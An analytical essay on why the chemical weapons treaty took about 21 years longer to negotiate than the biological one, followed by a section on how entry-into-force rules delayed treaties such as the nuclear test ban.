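Chemical and biological weapons both came before the same Geneva committee in August 1968, and largely the same governments negotiated over both. They adopted the Biological Weapons Convention in December 1971 and the Chemical Weapons Convention in September 1992, almost 21 years later. Only the chemical treaty provides for inspections, which are very thorough, and disputes over inspection explain perhaps half of the gap. Much of the rest arose because armies wanted to keep chemical weapons and had little use for biological ones.

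### How Britain split the problem in two

Governments had long treated chemical and biological weapons together. Gas caused about 1.3 million casualties in the First World War, including some 100,000 deaths, and in 1925 a conference in Geneva agreed on a protocol against using it. Biological weapons were added to the text only at Poland's suggestion, as Bernauer notes. The United States had first proposed banning exports of chemical weapons, but many states objected that this would favour countries that could already make them. Many also refused a ban on production, so the Geneva Protocol banned only use and left states free to build up stocks. About 40 states reserved a right to retaliate, which made the protocol little more than a promise by them not to use gas first.

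On 6 August 1968 Britain proposed a treaty on biological weapons alone. Armies had used gas and held large stocks of it, so a chemical ban would need inspections that governments were far from accepting. Few armies relied on biological weapons. British officials admitted that nobody could verify a biological ban in the usual sense, because laboratories that make vaccines can also make weapons, but they thought a ban was worth the risk. Their draft of 10 July 1969 prohibited making, keeping or using biological weapons, and allowed the UN Secretary-General to investigate complaints that someone had used them.

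The Soviet Union and its allies opposed negotiating the two bans separately and in September 1969 proposed a single ban on both weapons. They argued that a treaty on biological weapons alone would make chemical weapons look acceptable. The argument suited Moscow because the United States was using tear gas and herbicides in Vietnam and had not ratified the Geneva Protocol. But many non-aligned governments agreed with it, and chemical disarmament did fall behind once the two subjects were separated.

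On 25 November 1969 President Richard Nixon renounced biological warfare altogether and limited the American programme to defensive research. He renounced only the first use of lethal or incapacitating chemical weapons, so the United States kept its stocks for retaliation. In February 1970 he extended the biological ban to toxins, the poisons that living organisms produce. Nixon did not wait for a treaty or a Soviet promise. His government had nuclear weapons to deter an attack, and some of his advisers saw no reason to advertise a cheaper weapon of mass destruction to poorer countries. Verification also mattered less because the United States had already decided to give up biological weapons whatever the Soviet Union did.

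On 30 March 1971 the Soviet Union dropped its demand for a joint ban on chemical and biological weapons and submitted a draft covering only biological weapons and toxins. Its reasons are not fully clear, but relations with the United States were improving, and Soviet leaders may have concluded that a joint ban had no chance. The two countries submitted identical drafts on 5 August, and the General Assembly approved the treaty on 16 December.

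Nearly 21 of the 29 months between the British draft and adoption passed before the Soviet Union changed its position. Even for this quick treaty, negotiators therefore spent most of their time on whether to deal with biological and chemical weapons separately. Routine inspection did not cause that delay, because none of the drafts provided for it.

The final text is weaker than Britain's draft. The superpowers left out investigations by the Secretary-General and the explicit ban on use, which they thought the Geneva Protocol already covered. A party that suspects a breach can consult the other side or complain to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. Article IX obliges the parties to keep negotiating on chemical weapons, which reassured governments that had opposed treating the two kinds of weapon separately, but it sets no deadline.

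### What made the two weapons different

| | Biological weapons | Chemical weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Military view around 1970 | Unpredictable on the battlefield | Useful, and often used |
| Amount needed | A small culture can grow into a stock within weeks | Large stocks, often thousands of tons |
| Signs an inspector can look for | Equipment that vaccine and drug makers also use | Filled shells, storage sites and particular ingredients |
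| Checks in the treaty | Consultation, or a complaint to the Security Council | Declarations, routine inspections and challenge inspections |

Both treaties define the banned weapon largely by its purpose. The biological convention, as quoted by the Federation of American Scientists, prohibits agents "of types and in quantities that have no justification" for peaceful purposes. A laboratory may therefore hold anthrax to test a vaccine, but not to fill a bomb. Inspectors would have to judge whether the amount of anthrax and the equipment matched the stated purpose. For chemical weapons, inspectors can also count shells and compare a factory's purchases with its products.

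Governments worried more about cheating on a chemical weapons ban than on a biological one, and they had a better chance of detecting it. They therefore had good reason to spend time negotiating inspections for the chemical treaty and to leave them out of the biological one.

### Why a copy of the biological treaty was not enough

In March 1972, shortly before the biological convention opened for signature, the Soviet Union and its allies proposed a similar chemical treaty, under which each state would mainly police itself. Bernauer reports that some governments, particularly those of the United States and Britain, found this approach unacceptable, partly because chemical weapons had a higher military value than biological weapons.

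A quick chemical ban was therefore available twenty years before states adopted one. Western governments rejected it because they would have had to give up a useful weapon without knowing whether the other side had done the same. Disagreement over verification caused the delay, but Western governments insisted on verification because the weapons were militarily useful.

Bernauer finds that the Geneva talks of the 1970s also proceeded without much system or determination, and that until 1979 delegates discussed chemical weapons only in plenary meetings and informal consultations. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1974 to work out a joint proposal and began bilateral talks in 1976. They made progress on what to ban and destroy, but the United States wanted inspections that a suspected state could not refuse, and the Soviet Union wanted to keep the right to refuse. The bilateral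 talks and the test ban talks both ended in 1980, in the tense climate after the invasion of Afghanistan.

The Geneva committee set up its working group on chemical weapons in March 1980, which gave negotiators a regular place to discuss the subject. The group compiled 18 elements for a treaty in 1981, and its chairman proposed 24 the next year. In February 1983 Vice President George Bush told the committee what the United States would require. States would have to declare their stocks and production plants, and international inspectors would check the declarations, watch the destruction and visit certain civilian factories. The treaty would also need a procedure for dealing with suspected breaches.

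The United States then tried to show that this was practical by inviting delegates to its test plant for destroying chemical weapons at Tooele, Utah, in November 1983. Fifty diplomats from 30 countries came, according to the Federation of American Scientists, but the Soviet Union and its allies, except Romania, declined. In February 1984 the Soviet Union nevertheless accepted that inspectors could stay permanently at the sites where states destroyed their stocks. That left the harder problem of undeclared stocks.

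### "Anytime, anywhere", until Moscow agreed

On 18 April 1984 Bush presented a complete American draft. Its most disputed clause would have let inspectors visit any site that a government owned or controlled, at short notice and without right of refusal. The Soviet government immediately rejected the draft, objecting that the clause covered every factory in the Soviet economy but left out many privately owned American ones. The committee still used the draft as the basis for the rolling text, the joint draft that delegates revised after each session.

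Some observers suspected that the Reagan administration had asked for inspections because it expected the Soviet Union to refuse them. The administration was also seeking money for binary weapons, shells in which two less toxic chemicals mix to form nerve gas, and began producing them in December 1987. But in July 1986 the United States became the first member of the Conference on Disarmament to reveal where it stored its chemical weapons, which the suspicion does not explain. The administration may have wanted both a verified treaty and a new weapon in case the talks failed. Some officials argued that the new shells would give Moscow a reason to negotiate.

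In August 1987 the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, told the Conference that his country would accept challenge inspections without a right of refusal. One chronology from the Federation of American Scientists dates this to 6 August and another to 11–12 August. In October the Soviet Union showed foreign delegations its previously secret site at Shikhany, and in December it announced that its chemical stocks contained no more than 50,000 tons of poisonous substances.

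Soviet refusal was not the only serious obstacle. After it ended, a treaty took another five years, partly because the United States now had to consider what foreign inspectors might see at its own secret laboratories and military bases. In May 1991 it dropped its demand for inspections "anytime, anywhere". Two months later it joined Britain, Australia and Japan in proposing a more limited system.

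The solution was "managed access", which allows a state that receives a challenge inspection to cover sensitive equipment, switch off computers or let inspectors choose a few rooms at random, as long as it makes every reasonable effort to show that it is complying. The convention requires at least 12 hours' notice before the team arrives in the country, and the host then has up to 108 hours to let it into the disputed site. The inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of the organisation's executive council vote to stop it. The negotiators of the test ban later chose instead to require a majority of its council to approve each inspection.

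The two sides had argued for years about inspections that a country could not refuse, and the final rules were weaker than what both had accepted in principle by 1987. No government requested a challenge inspection in the convention's first 25 years. The provision's main effect has probably been to make cheating look riskier, which is hard to measure.

### Halabja and the chemical companies

Iraq used gas repeatedly in its war with Iran in the 1980s. On 16 March 1988 its aircraft attacked the Kurdish town of Halabja and killed several thousand people, most of them civilians. President Reagan called for an international conference that September, and 149 states met in Paris in January 1989. They promised not to use chemical weapons and asked for a treaty "at an early date".

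The attacks on Halabja made a chemical ban more urgent, but it is harder to show that they resolved any of the disputes, and states did not adopt the treaty until four and a half years later. The attacks also showed that gas could still be effective against unprotected people, which gave some governments a reason to want it. Several Arab governments argued in Paris that they could not be expected to give up chemical weapons while Israel kept nuclear ones, and some of them refused to sign the convention in 1993.

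The United States and the Soviet Union began disclosing their chemical weapons stocks and planning to destroy them before the treaty was ready. In September 1989 they signed a memorandum on exchanging data, and in December they exchanged general figures on their weapons and facilities. On 1 June 1990 Presidents Bush and Gorbachev agreed to reduce their stocks to no more than 5,000 tons each by the end of 2002, with inspectors to confirm the destruction. This would have required the United States to destroy around 84 per cent of its stock, which it disclosed in 1996 was about 31,000 tons, and the Soviet Union to destroy about 90 per cent if it had 50,000 tons. The accord never entered into force, but it showed other governments that the two largest owners no longer intended to rely on these weapons.

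Civilian factories can make poison gas or its ingredients, so inspecting only military stocks would have left a gap. Thiodiglycol, for example, is used in ballpoint ink but can also be turned into mustard gas. Negotiators sorted chemicals into three lists, or schedules, according to their danger and their civilian uses. States may make Schedule 1 chemicals, such as nerve agents, only in very small amounts. Schedule 2 contains chemicals that could be used for weapons and also have limited civilian uses, and Schedule 3 contains those that industry produces on a large scale. Inspections are strictest for Schedule 1 and least strict for Schedule 3.

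Companies worried that inspections would expose trade secrets and interrupt production. In February 1989 the United States held a three-day trial inspection at a private chemical plant, and other members of the Conference, including the Soviet Union, later held their own. In September 1989, industry representatives met officials from 67 countries in Canberra, said they were willing to help conclude a global ban, and accepted a role in policing themselves. Industry made the treaty longer and the drafting slower, but it does not seem to have blocked the talks for long. Many companies had a reason to cooperate, since an agreed inspection system would help separate their trade from the weapons business.

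### The last two per cent

In September 1989 Bush, by then president, offered to destroy 98 per cent of American chemical weapons within eight years of the treaty's entry into force, if the Soviet Union also joined. The United States would give up the rest only after every country capable of making chemical weapons had joined. Based on the stock it later disclosed, the remaining 2 per cent would be roughly 600 tons, still a serious arsenal. Many governments without chemical weapons feared a repeat of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, with one set of rules for countries that had the weapons and another for everyone else.

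Until late in the negotiations, the United States also wanted to keep the right to retaliate with gas. Most delegations wanted the word "use" in the convention's title, but the United States opposed this without publicly giving a reason. Bernauer suspected that the problem was reconciling the new treaty with the Geneva Protocol, under which many states had reserved the right to retaliate.

On 13 May 1991 Bush gave up both positions. The United States would renounce chemical weapons for any purpose, including retaliation, and destroy its entire stock within ten years of the treaty's entry into force. Bush also asked the Conference to set a target date and, if necessary, stay in session until it finished. The Conference normally met for only about six months a year, so the time delegates had spent away from Geneva since 1984 added up to several years.

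The timing of the concession on retaliation suggests why chemical weapons had become dispensable. The Soviet army was withdrawing from central Europe, and ten weeks earlier the United States and its allies had defeated Iraq, which had chemical weapons, without using any of their own. The concession depended more on these changes than on any new method of verification.

In March 1992 the Australian foreign minister, Garth Evans, presented a draft with compromises on the remaining disputes. On 22 June the committee's chairman, Adolf Ritter von Wagner of Germany, presented a complete text that used agreed compromises where they existed and his own wording elsewhere. The United States accepted it a month later. Von Wagner offered some changes on 7 August to satisfy other delegations, and the Conference adopted the convention on 3 September, 73 days after receiving his June text.

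### Which delay had which cause?

The table divides the 24 years of the chemical talks into periods and lists the obstacle that seems to have mattered most in each. Several obstacles existed at once for most of that time, so these choices are a matter of judgement.

| Period | What held up a chemical treaty | Main cause | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 1968 to March 1972 | Whether to treat the two weapons together, then work on the biological treaty | Rivalry | 3 y 7 m |
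| March 1972 to July 1980 | Western refusal of a ban without inspections, and Soviet refusal of compulsory ones | Verification | 8 y 4 m |
| July 1980 to April 1984 | The end of bilateral talks and worsening relations | Rivalry | 3 y 9 m |
| April 1984 to August 1987 | Soviet resistance to challenge inspections without refusal | Verification | 3 y 4 m |
| August 1987 to May 1991 | The American reserve and right to retaliate, with work on industry rules under way | Rivalry and military value | 3 y 9 m |
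| May 1991 to September 1992 | Limits on inspectors' access and other final compromises | Verification | 1 y 4 m |

By this count, verification was the main cause of delay for 13 of the 24 years. But Bernauer's description of the 1970s suggests governments were not trying very hard, and the superpowers did not begin bilateral talks until 1976. If the years from 1972 to 1976 are counted as neglect instead, verification was the main cause for about nine years. Industry was not the main cause of delay in any period, although it added work in the last two.

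### What the faster treaty failed to prevent

While the chemical talks continued, the Soviet Union violated the biological treaty. It was one of the three governments that kept the treaty's official records, yet it expanded its biological weapons programme in the early 1970s. The programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people, many of them in institutes that claimed to develop medicines and vaccines.

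In April 1979 an outbreak of anthrax killed at least 64 people in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk. American officials suspected a leak from a military laboratory, while Soviet officials for years blamed contaminated meat. The Biological Weapons Convention gave no one the right to send inspectors, and the Soviet Union would have vetoed any action on a complaint to the Security Council.

Russian President Boris Yeltsin announced in 1992 that he was ending his country's biological weapons research. That September, Russia agreed to exchange information and site visits with the United States and Britain. The arrangement broke down within a few years, before Russia had opened its military biological laboratories to either country.

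Evidence from Iraq suggests that inspectors would have found it difficult to expose the Soviet programme. After the Gulf War of 1991, the Security Council gave UN inspectors far greater powers than any treaty has offered, but Iraq did not admit to an offensive biological programme until July 1995. Routine visits to Soviet vaccine plants could easily have produced no conclusive evidence.

An investigation of the 1979 anthrax outbreak at Sverdlovsk would have had a better chance of success. When American and Russian scientists studied the outbreak in the early 1990s, they could still establish that most of the victims had been in a narrow strip downwind of the military laboratory on a single day. Inspectors with a right to visit in 1979 would probably have learned enough to disprove the Soviet claim that tainted meat was the cause, even without entering the laboratory. The biological treaty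 therefore lacked a way to investigate specific suspicions, a more modest provision than full verification. The original British draft had provided for investigations of alleged use, but not of laboratory accidents.

### Why the biological protocol failed

After the Cold War, the parties to the Biological Weapons Convention tried to add a way of checking compliance. In 1991 they asked a group of experts to look for possible measures, and by September 1993 the group had assessed 21, including data exchanges and on-site inspections. A year later, 79 parties agreed to set up the Ad Hoc Group, which began drafting a legally binding protocol in 1995.

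In March 2001 the group's chairman, Tibor Tóth of Hungary, presented a complete text with his own compromises, much as von Wagner had done. Under this text, states would have declared certain facilities, including some biodefence laboratories, and received occasional visits to check the accuracy of their declarations. Parties could also have requested an investigation of a suspected breach.

On 25 July the United States rejected the text and said that further changes could not save it. American officials argued that the protocol would do little to catch a determined cheat and would expose secrets about biological defence and commercial research. Both objections could be valid, because a visitor to a drug factory may see a valuable process without being able to tell whether the same equipment made anthrax the month before. Critics replied that the objections called for opposite changes, since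 stricter visits would catch more cheats but also reveal more secrets.

American drug companies had lobbied against routine visits, and industry probably did more to obstruct this treaty than the chemical one. Inspectors at chemical companies were mainly looking for known substances, but in biology they would need to see strains and methods that may be a company's most valuable property.

Other governments besides the United States had objections. Several developing countries, including Iran, wanted the protocol to restrain Western export controls on biological equipment, and the Western governments refused. The text might not have reached consensus even with American support. Once the United States withdrew that support, the other governments did not have to show whether they would have accepted the protocol.

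This failure was therefore due partly to verification and partly to industry. Rivalry played a smaller part than it had in the chemical talks. The chairman of each negotiation produced a compromise text late in the talks. The United States accepted the chemical text within a month but rejected the biological protocol within four months. The difference was due to American policy rather than drafting skill. In 1992 the American government wanted a chemical treaty, while in 2001 a new administration saw little benefit in adding a protocol to an existing ban.

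### The working group's last five days

For two decades after 2001, the parties met regularly but did not negotiate on verification. In December 2022 they set up a working group to recommend ways of strengthening the treaty, "including possible legally-binding measures". Its mandate, reproduced in the BWC Working Group's *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025), covers seven subjects, one of which is compliance and verification. The group decides by consensus. The parties stated that the working group does not replace the Ad Hoc Group, whose 1994 mandate still formally exists.

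They allowed the new group fifteen days of substantive meetings a year from 2023 to 2026 and urged it to finish before the end of 2025. That total of sixty days is about twelve working weeks over four years, less than half the time the Conference on Disarmament normally met in a single year during the chemical talks. The group did not adopt its final report in December 2025, and Guthrie (2025) records that it planned to continue in 2026.

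*The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (Guthrie, 2026) gives a daily account of the latest session, held in Geneva from 17 to 21 August 2026. The chairman, Frederico Meyer of Brazil, marks text green when delegations have formally agreed on it and yellow when they have agreed only in private consultations. On the first day several delegations refused to turn yellow text green, and Meyer asked why they had informally accepted wording that they could not accept in public. By the end of the week 93.5 per cent of the draft was green or yellow, but the session adopted only a procedural report.

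That percentage is rather optimistic. Delegations that do not accept the whole report may withdraw their agreement to any paragraph, and the remaining text concerns some of the oldest disputes. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) describes transfer controls as deeply contested. Some states want easier access to biological materials and technology, while others want to keep their power to refuse exports. The failed protocol had left this dispute, among others, unsettled.

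Guthrie names Iran and Russia as the two delegations that had objected to the draft in earlier sessions. In August the United States also questioned references to legally binding measures. According to a machine transcript published by the United Nations, Russia insisted at the closing meeting on keeping brackets around a paragraph that it linked to the use of consensus. Delegations had agreed on almost all the points about verification, but those points only determine what a further group could discuss. Even if the report passes, states will still have to decide whether to negotiate verification.

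Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who presided over the 2022 conference, warned delegates that if they failed to agree, the process could collapse and return them to where they were in 2021. The group's final session is due on 7–11 December 2026, according to *Working Group on the Strengthening of the Convention tenth session*, a notice from the UN's disarmament office (UNODA). The group's report would go to a review conference in 2027. Meyer has suggested that the conference should put some recommendations into effect immediately, because any that first need another process might have to wait until the next review conference in 2032.

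### Does verification set the pace?

The two conventions seem to support this. The Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspections, took 2 years and 5 months to negotiate, while the Chemical Weapons Convention, which has them, took 8 years and 6 months. But chemical weapons were also more useful to armies, and two treaties are too few to tell which difference mattered more. The differences are linked, because states are slower to give up a valuable weapon and demand more proof that others have given it up.

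The Soviet proposal of 1972 helps to separate the two explanations. Verification alone does not explain the delay, because the West could have had a quick chemical treaty by leaving inspections out, as it had just done for biological weapons. It refused because chemical weapons had more military value. Governments had also accepted a ban without inspection in 1963, on nuclear weapons in orbit, which they did not much want. Military value therefore influenced whether states insisted on verification, and once they did, working out the details took years.

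The end of the Cold War better explains the final stage of the chemical talks. The United States gave up its reserve and its right to retaliate when it no longer expected to fight the Soviet army in Europe. But the important Soviet concession came in 1987, under Gorbachev, before the Cold War ended. And governments negotiated the biological protocol entirely after the Cold War, yet it failed despite better relations. That failure is the strongest evidence that verification alone can stop an agreement when the technology is hard to inspect.

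The protocol was an unusual test, however, because biological weapons were already banned. Rejecting the chemical treaty in 1992 would have meant losing both the ban and the inspections, but a government that rejected the protocol in 2001 lost only the inspections. The negotiators of 1971 had given up the chance to tie the two together when they banned biological weapons without settling how to check compliance. They could reasonably believe that an unverified ban was better than none, and they could not have known how long it would take to agree on checks.

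The biological convention, adopted nearly 55 years ago, still has no inspectors. Inspection under the chemical convention has not prevented every violation. Syria joined in 2013, failed to declare all of its weapons and used sarin again in 2017. But investigators could collect samples and publish findings, and in July 2023 international inspectors confirmed that the last of the stocks declared by the convention's members had been destroyed.

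## Why do signed treaties wait before they bind?

The Chemical Weapons Convention opened for signature in January 1993 but did not bind any state for more than four years. Some of the delay was domestic, because governments had to write new laws and parliaments had to approve them. The rest depended on the entry-into-force clause, which sets how many states, and sometimes which ones, must ratify a treaty before it takes effect.

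### Which ratifications count

The last column applies each treaty's rule to the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty, which 179 states have ratified. They do not include the United States, which has not ratified it, or Russia, which withdrew its ratification in 2023.

| Treaty | Ratifications required | Time to entry into force | Would this rule have brought the 1996 test ban into force by now? |
|---|---|---|---|
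| IAEA Statute | 18, including three of Britain, Canada, France, the Soviet Union and the United States | 9 m | Yes |
| Partial Test Ban Treaty | Britain, the Soviet Union and the United States | 2 m | No |
| Outer Space Treaty | The same three and two others | 8 m | No |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | The same three and 40 others | 1 y 8 m | No |
| Biological Weapons Convention | The same three and 19 others | 3 y | No |
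| Moon Agreement | Any five, then 30 days | 4 y 7 m | Yes |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | Any 65, then 180 days, and at least two years after opening | 4 y 4 m | Yes |
| Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty | 44 named states, then 180 days, and at least two years after opening | over 30 y | No |

Britain, the Soviet Union and the United States were the depositaries of the space, non-proliferation and biological treaties, which means they kept the official records. The negotiators required all three to ratify each treaty before it took effect, which ensured that neither superpower would be bound while the other stayed free. All three deposited their ratifications of the biological convention on 26 March 1975, and it entered into force that day. The three-year delay was largely due to a dispute between the US Senate and the administration over whether the Geneva Protocol of 1925 covered tear gas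 and herbicides.

The number of ratifications a treaty requires is a poor guide to how long it waits, as the Moon Agreement shows. In a list of 50 agreements by Knowledge Ecology International, a research group, the 1992 climate convention needed 50 ratifications and got them in less than two years, while a convention on shipwrecks and other underwater heritage needed 20 and took more than seven. The list has at least one serious error, dating the landmine ban's entry into force ten years late, but these two entries are correct.

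### Four years for the chemical convention

The negotiators of the chemical convention set a minimum wait of two years because its inspectorate did not exist yet. A preparatory commission of the signatories began work in The Hague in February 1993. It had to write inspection procedures and the forms for states to declare their stocks and factories, choose equipment, set rules for protecting trade secrets, and find laboratories to analyse samples. It also had to recruit and train inspectors, but it could hardly keep them on the payroll without knowing when they would start. The 180 days after the 65th ratification gave it time to hire them.

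The convention could have entered into force in January 1995, but it was still far short of the 65 ratifications it needed. Many governments first had to pass laws that would let foreign inspectors into private factories, and some were waiting for the United States and Russia, which had nearly all the declared weapons, to ratify.

President Clinton sent the Chemical Weapons Convention to the Senate in November 1993. A treaty needs the votes of two thirds of the senators present, or 67 if all 100 attend. After the Republicans won control of the Senate in 1994, Jesse Helms, who opposed the convention, became chairman of the Foreign Relations Committee. He held it back while he pressed the administration to reorganise the State Department. The Senate was due to vote in September 1996, but Bob Dole, the Republican candidate for president, opposed the convention, and the administration asked for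 a postponement because it expected to lose.

Hungary deposited the 65th ratification of the Chemical Weapons Convention on 31 October 1996, so the convention would enter into force on 29 April 1997 whether or not the US Senate approved it. If the United States had not ratified by then, it would have no seat on the executive council and no American inspectors, and its companies would face limits on trade in certain chemicals. The American chemical industry's association warned that this could cost up to $600 million a year in sales. The Senate approved the convention on 24 April by 74 votes to 26, and the United States ratified it the next day. Russia ratified it in November.

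To win those votes, Clinton accepted 28 conditions, including one that forbids inspectors to send samples out of the country for analysis, and agreed to much of the reorganisation Helms wanted. The convention also had the support of military leaders and the chemical industry, and Congress had already ordered the destruction of most of the American stock. But that support and that order were already in place in September 1996, when the convention lacked the votes. The most obvious differences between the two attempts are the fixed deadline, which the Senate could not move, and the end of the election campaign.

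### The test ban's list of 44

The negotiators of the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty gave up this advantage. Britain, China and Russia wanted to ensure that the treaty would bind India, Pakistan and Israel as well as the five recognised nuclear powers. The drafters used a general criterion rather than naming those countries. Reaching Critical Will's *Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty (CTBT)* gives the criterion as membership of the Conference on Disarmament together with possession of power or research reactors, which produced a list of 44 states. Israel and North Korea were among the 23 new members the Conference had admitted in June 1996, weeks before the text was final.

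The treaty enters into force 180 days after all 44 have ratified, as the CTBTO explains, so any one of them can stop it for everyone. The effect of such a rule is easy to underestimate. If each state on the list has a probability p of ratifying, and the states decide independently, the chance that all of them do is:

p⁴⁴

If each required state has a 98 per cent chance of ratifying, the treaty has a 41 per cent chance of entering into force. If each has a 95 per cent chance, the treaty's chance falls to about 10 per cent. Under the chemical convention's rule, 65 ratifications would be nearly certain even if each of its 165 signatories had only a 50 per cent chance of ratifying. These calculations assume that governments decide independently. In practice they do not, which can raise or lower the chance of entry into force. Pakistan, for example, has tied its position to India's, so if India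 refuses to ratify, Pakistan does too.

Nine of the 44 required ratifications are missing in 2026, according to The Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026). The United States, China, Egypt, Iran and Israel have signed but not ratified. India, Pakistan and North Korea have not signed. Russia withdrew its ratification. In July, Tonga became the 179th state to ratify, but it is not one of the 44, so its ratification brought the treaty no closer to entry into force.

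Clinton was the first to sign, on 24 September 1996, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Bill Clinton Signs the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*. He sent the treaty to the Senate a year later, but Helms refused to hold hearings until the Senate had dealt with two other agreements he disliked. Democrats had been demanding a debate, and in the autumn of 1999 they were suddenly offered a vote within about two weeks. They accepted before counting their support. When it became clear that the treaty would fail, 62 senators signed a letter asking for a delay, but a few opponents insisted on going ahead. The Senate rejected the treaty on 13 October by 51 votes to 48.

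Opponents argued that other countries could hide very small tests and that the United States might one day need to test its ageing weapons. Both arguments were serious, but the entry-into-force rule also meant that the United States lost little by acting on them. The test ban's organisation could not start work without US ratification, so refusing did not cause the United States to lose a seat or any trade. Refusing the chemical convention would have left it outside a working organisation.

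The *Draft Final Declaration and Measures to Promote the Entry into Force* (2025), from the Conference on Facilitating the Entry into Force of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, lists the dates of ratification. By the time the Senate voted, just over three years after the treaty opened for signature, 26 of the 44 states had ratified it. Ten more ratified later, the last of them Indonesia in February 2012. The vote may have discouraged others, but the willing governments would probably have ratified first anyway.

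Russia was one of those ten. According to *Договор, не испытанный временем* (2026), an article in the Russian newspaper Kommersant, it ratified the treaty on 30 June 2000 and withdrew its ratification on 3 November 2023 to match the United States, which had announced during Donald Trump's first term that it would not seek ratification. Russian officials blame Washington for the fact that the treaty has not entered into force. If the United States ratified, eight other states would still need to do so, although its decision might well persuade some of them.

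Russia remains a signatory, so it should not act to defeat the treaty's purpose. The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties places the same duty on states that have ratified a treaty not yet in force, but only if its entry into force is "not unduly delayed". After thirty years, a government could argue that this condition is no longer met.

The states that have ratified cannot shorten the list, because the treaty allows amendments only once it is in force. They may hold conferences on how to speed up ratification, and have done so since 1999.

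### What studies of ratification found

In the largest relevant study, *Delayed Ratification*, Haftel and Thompson (2011) examined 2,595 bilateral treaties protecting foreign investors, signed from 1959 to 2007. They measured the months from signature to entry into force and estimated how features of the two countries affected the rate at which waiting treaties entered into force. Like the Kaplan-Meier estimate, their method includes treaties that had not yet entered into force. About 80 per cent of the treaties were in force by 2007, and more than 90 per cent of those had taken less than five years.

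Formal legal hurdles had the clearest effect on the wait. Haftel and Thompson scored each country from zero, where no legislature has to approve a treaty, to three, where a supermajority must, as in the United States. They used the higher score in each pair, assuming that the slower country sets the pace. Their model predicts that almost all treaties enter into force within five years when there is no hurdle, and about half do when both chambers of a parliament have to approve.

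Wider political constraints, such as courts and opposition parties that can block a government, also slowed ratification. The model predicts that about half of treaties enter into force within five years when these constraints are weak and about a quarter when they are strong. That gap looks too wide, because Haftel and Thompson report a difference in rates of about 8 per cent for a typical increase in constraints, so the direction of the effect is more certain than its size. Allies and countries with larger economies ratified faster, and more democratic pairs ratified slightly faster. Haftel and Thompson suggest that open political systems make it easier to anticipate problems before anyone signs.

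A treaty between two countries needs both to ratify, just as the test ban needs every state on its list. The findings on legal hurdles should therefore apply best to treaties that require particular states, and they do help explain the American refusal to ratify the test ban. They explain the other missing states less well. Haftel and Thompson give Israel a score of zero for legal hurdles, yet it has left the test ban unratified for thirty years, while Algeria has the same score as the United States and ratified in 2003. North Korea's leader doesn't risk losing a parliamentary vote either. Most of the nine missing states haven't ratified because the government itself wants to keep the option of testing or is waiting to see what a rival does.

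Haftel and Thompson chose to study investment treaties partly to avoid the complications of multilateral ones. They warn that a leader may sign a multilateral treaty without meaning to ratify it, expecting other states to hold it up and take the blame, or may delay in order to bargain with states that have already joined. On a list of 44 states, a leader has many others to blame.

Elsig and Milewicz, in *The Politics of Treaty Signature*, studied whether states that take a larger part in negotiations commit sooner. They examined 52 multilateral treaties concluded between 1990 and 2005, including the chemical convention, the test ban and the landmine ban. They first measured participation by the size of each state's mission to the UN in New York. Each additional diplomat raised the likelihood of signature by 0.8 to 1.9 per cent, depending on the model. For 13 prominent treaties, they could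 count the delegates at the talks, and each additional delegate raised the likelihood by 1.5 to 5.3 per cent. Neither measure had an effect on ratification once they allowed for differences such as democracy and wealth.

One proposed explanation is that diplomats become attached to a text they helped write and to the colleagues they wrote it with, so they urge their governments to sign. Diplomats have much less influence over the parliaments that decide on ratification. The evidence for this explanation comes mostly from diplomats' recollections of one environmental agreement. A simpler possibility is that governments send more people to talks whose results they already want. The finding about ratification does not depend on which explanation is right. The United States, which had the largest mission, signed the test ban first.

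In this study, treaties on security were 18 to 19 per cent more likely to be ratified than those on human rights. That is weak evidence about arms control, because the security group also includes treaties on crime and diplomatic relations, and the chemical convention is the only disarmament treaty among the 13 whose delegations were counted. *Leader ideology and state commitment to multilateral treaties* (Vignoli and Onderco, 2024) found that countries with left-wing leaders ratified faster, but only in democracies and only during the Cold War. That finding is also weak evidence about arms control, because only 13 of the paper's 350 treaties concern disarmament.

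### Beginning before entry into force

States do not always have to wait for a treaty to enter into force. Under the Vienna Convention, they can agree to apply all or part of it provisionally until then, and a state can usually stop doing so by giving notice that it does not intend to join. When Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention on 14 September 2013, it would normally have been bound 30 days later, but it promised to apply the convention at once, and inspectors reached Damascus on 1 October.

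Provisional application helps only when governments are willing to use it, and it can be risky for them. In 2014 an arbitration tribunal ordered Russia to pay about $50 billion to shareholders of the oil company Yukos under an energy treaty that Russia had applied provisionally but never ratified. Parliaments also have reason to object when a government takes on treaty duties before parliament has voted.

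In November 1996 the test ban's signatories took the more limited step of setting up a preparatory commission with a provisional technical secretariat in Vienna, and construction of the monitoring network began the next year, according to Kommersant's *Что такое ДВЗЯИ*. As of September 2025, 307 of the 337 planned stations and laboratories were certified. They send their data to Vienna on what the signatories call a testing and provisional basis. The network detected all six North Korean nuclear tests.

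The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty is not yet in force, but its monitoring facilities already operate, as Robert Floyd, the head of the treaty's organisation, described in an interview with Chernenko, *Меня тревожит, когда государства допускают возвращение к ядерным испытаниям*. Russia has 32 of the facilities and still operates them. It completed the last one in December 2023, a month after withdrawing its ratification. On-site inspections cannot begin until the treaty is in force, so the organisation rehearses them. About 250 experts from more than 60 countries, including Russia, took part in a mock inspection in Namibia in 2026.

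Building the test ban's monitoring network early has given governments most of the monitoring before the treaty takes effect. It has probably also weakened one reason to ratify, since all 188 signatories can use the data, including six that are not parties but whose ratification is required. The chemical convention reserved its main benefits for states that had joined, which helped persuade the US Senate to approve it. The test ban's signatories could hardly have done the same, because any of 44 states can block the treaty by not ratifying, and they might have waited thirty years without a network.

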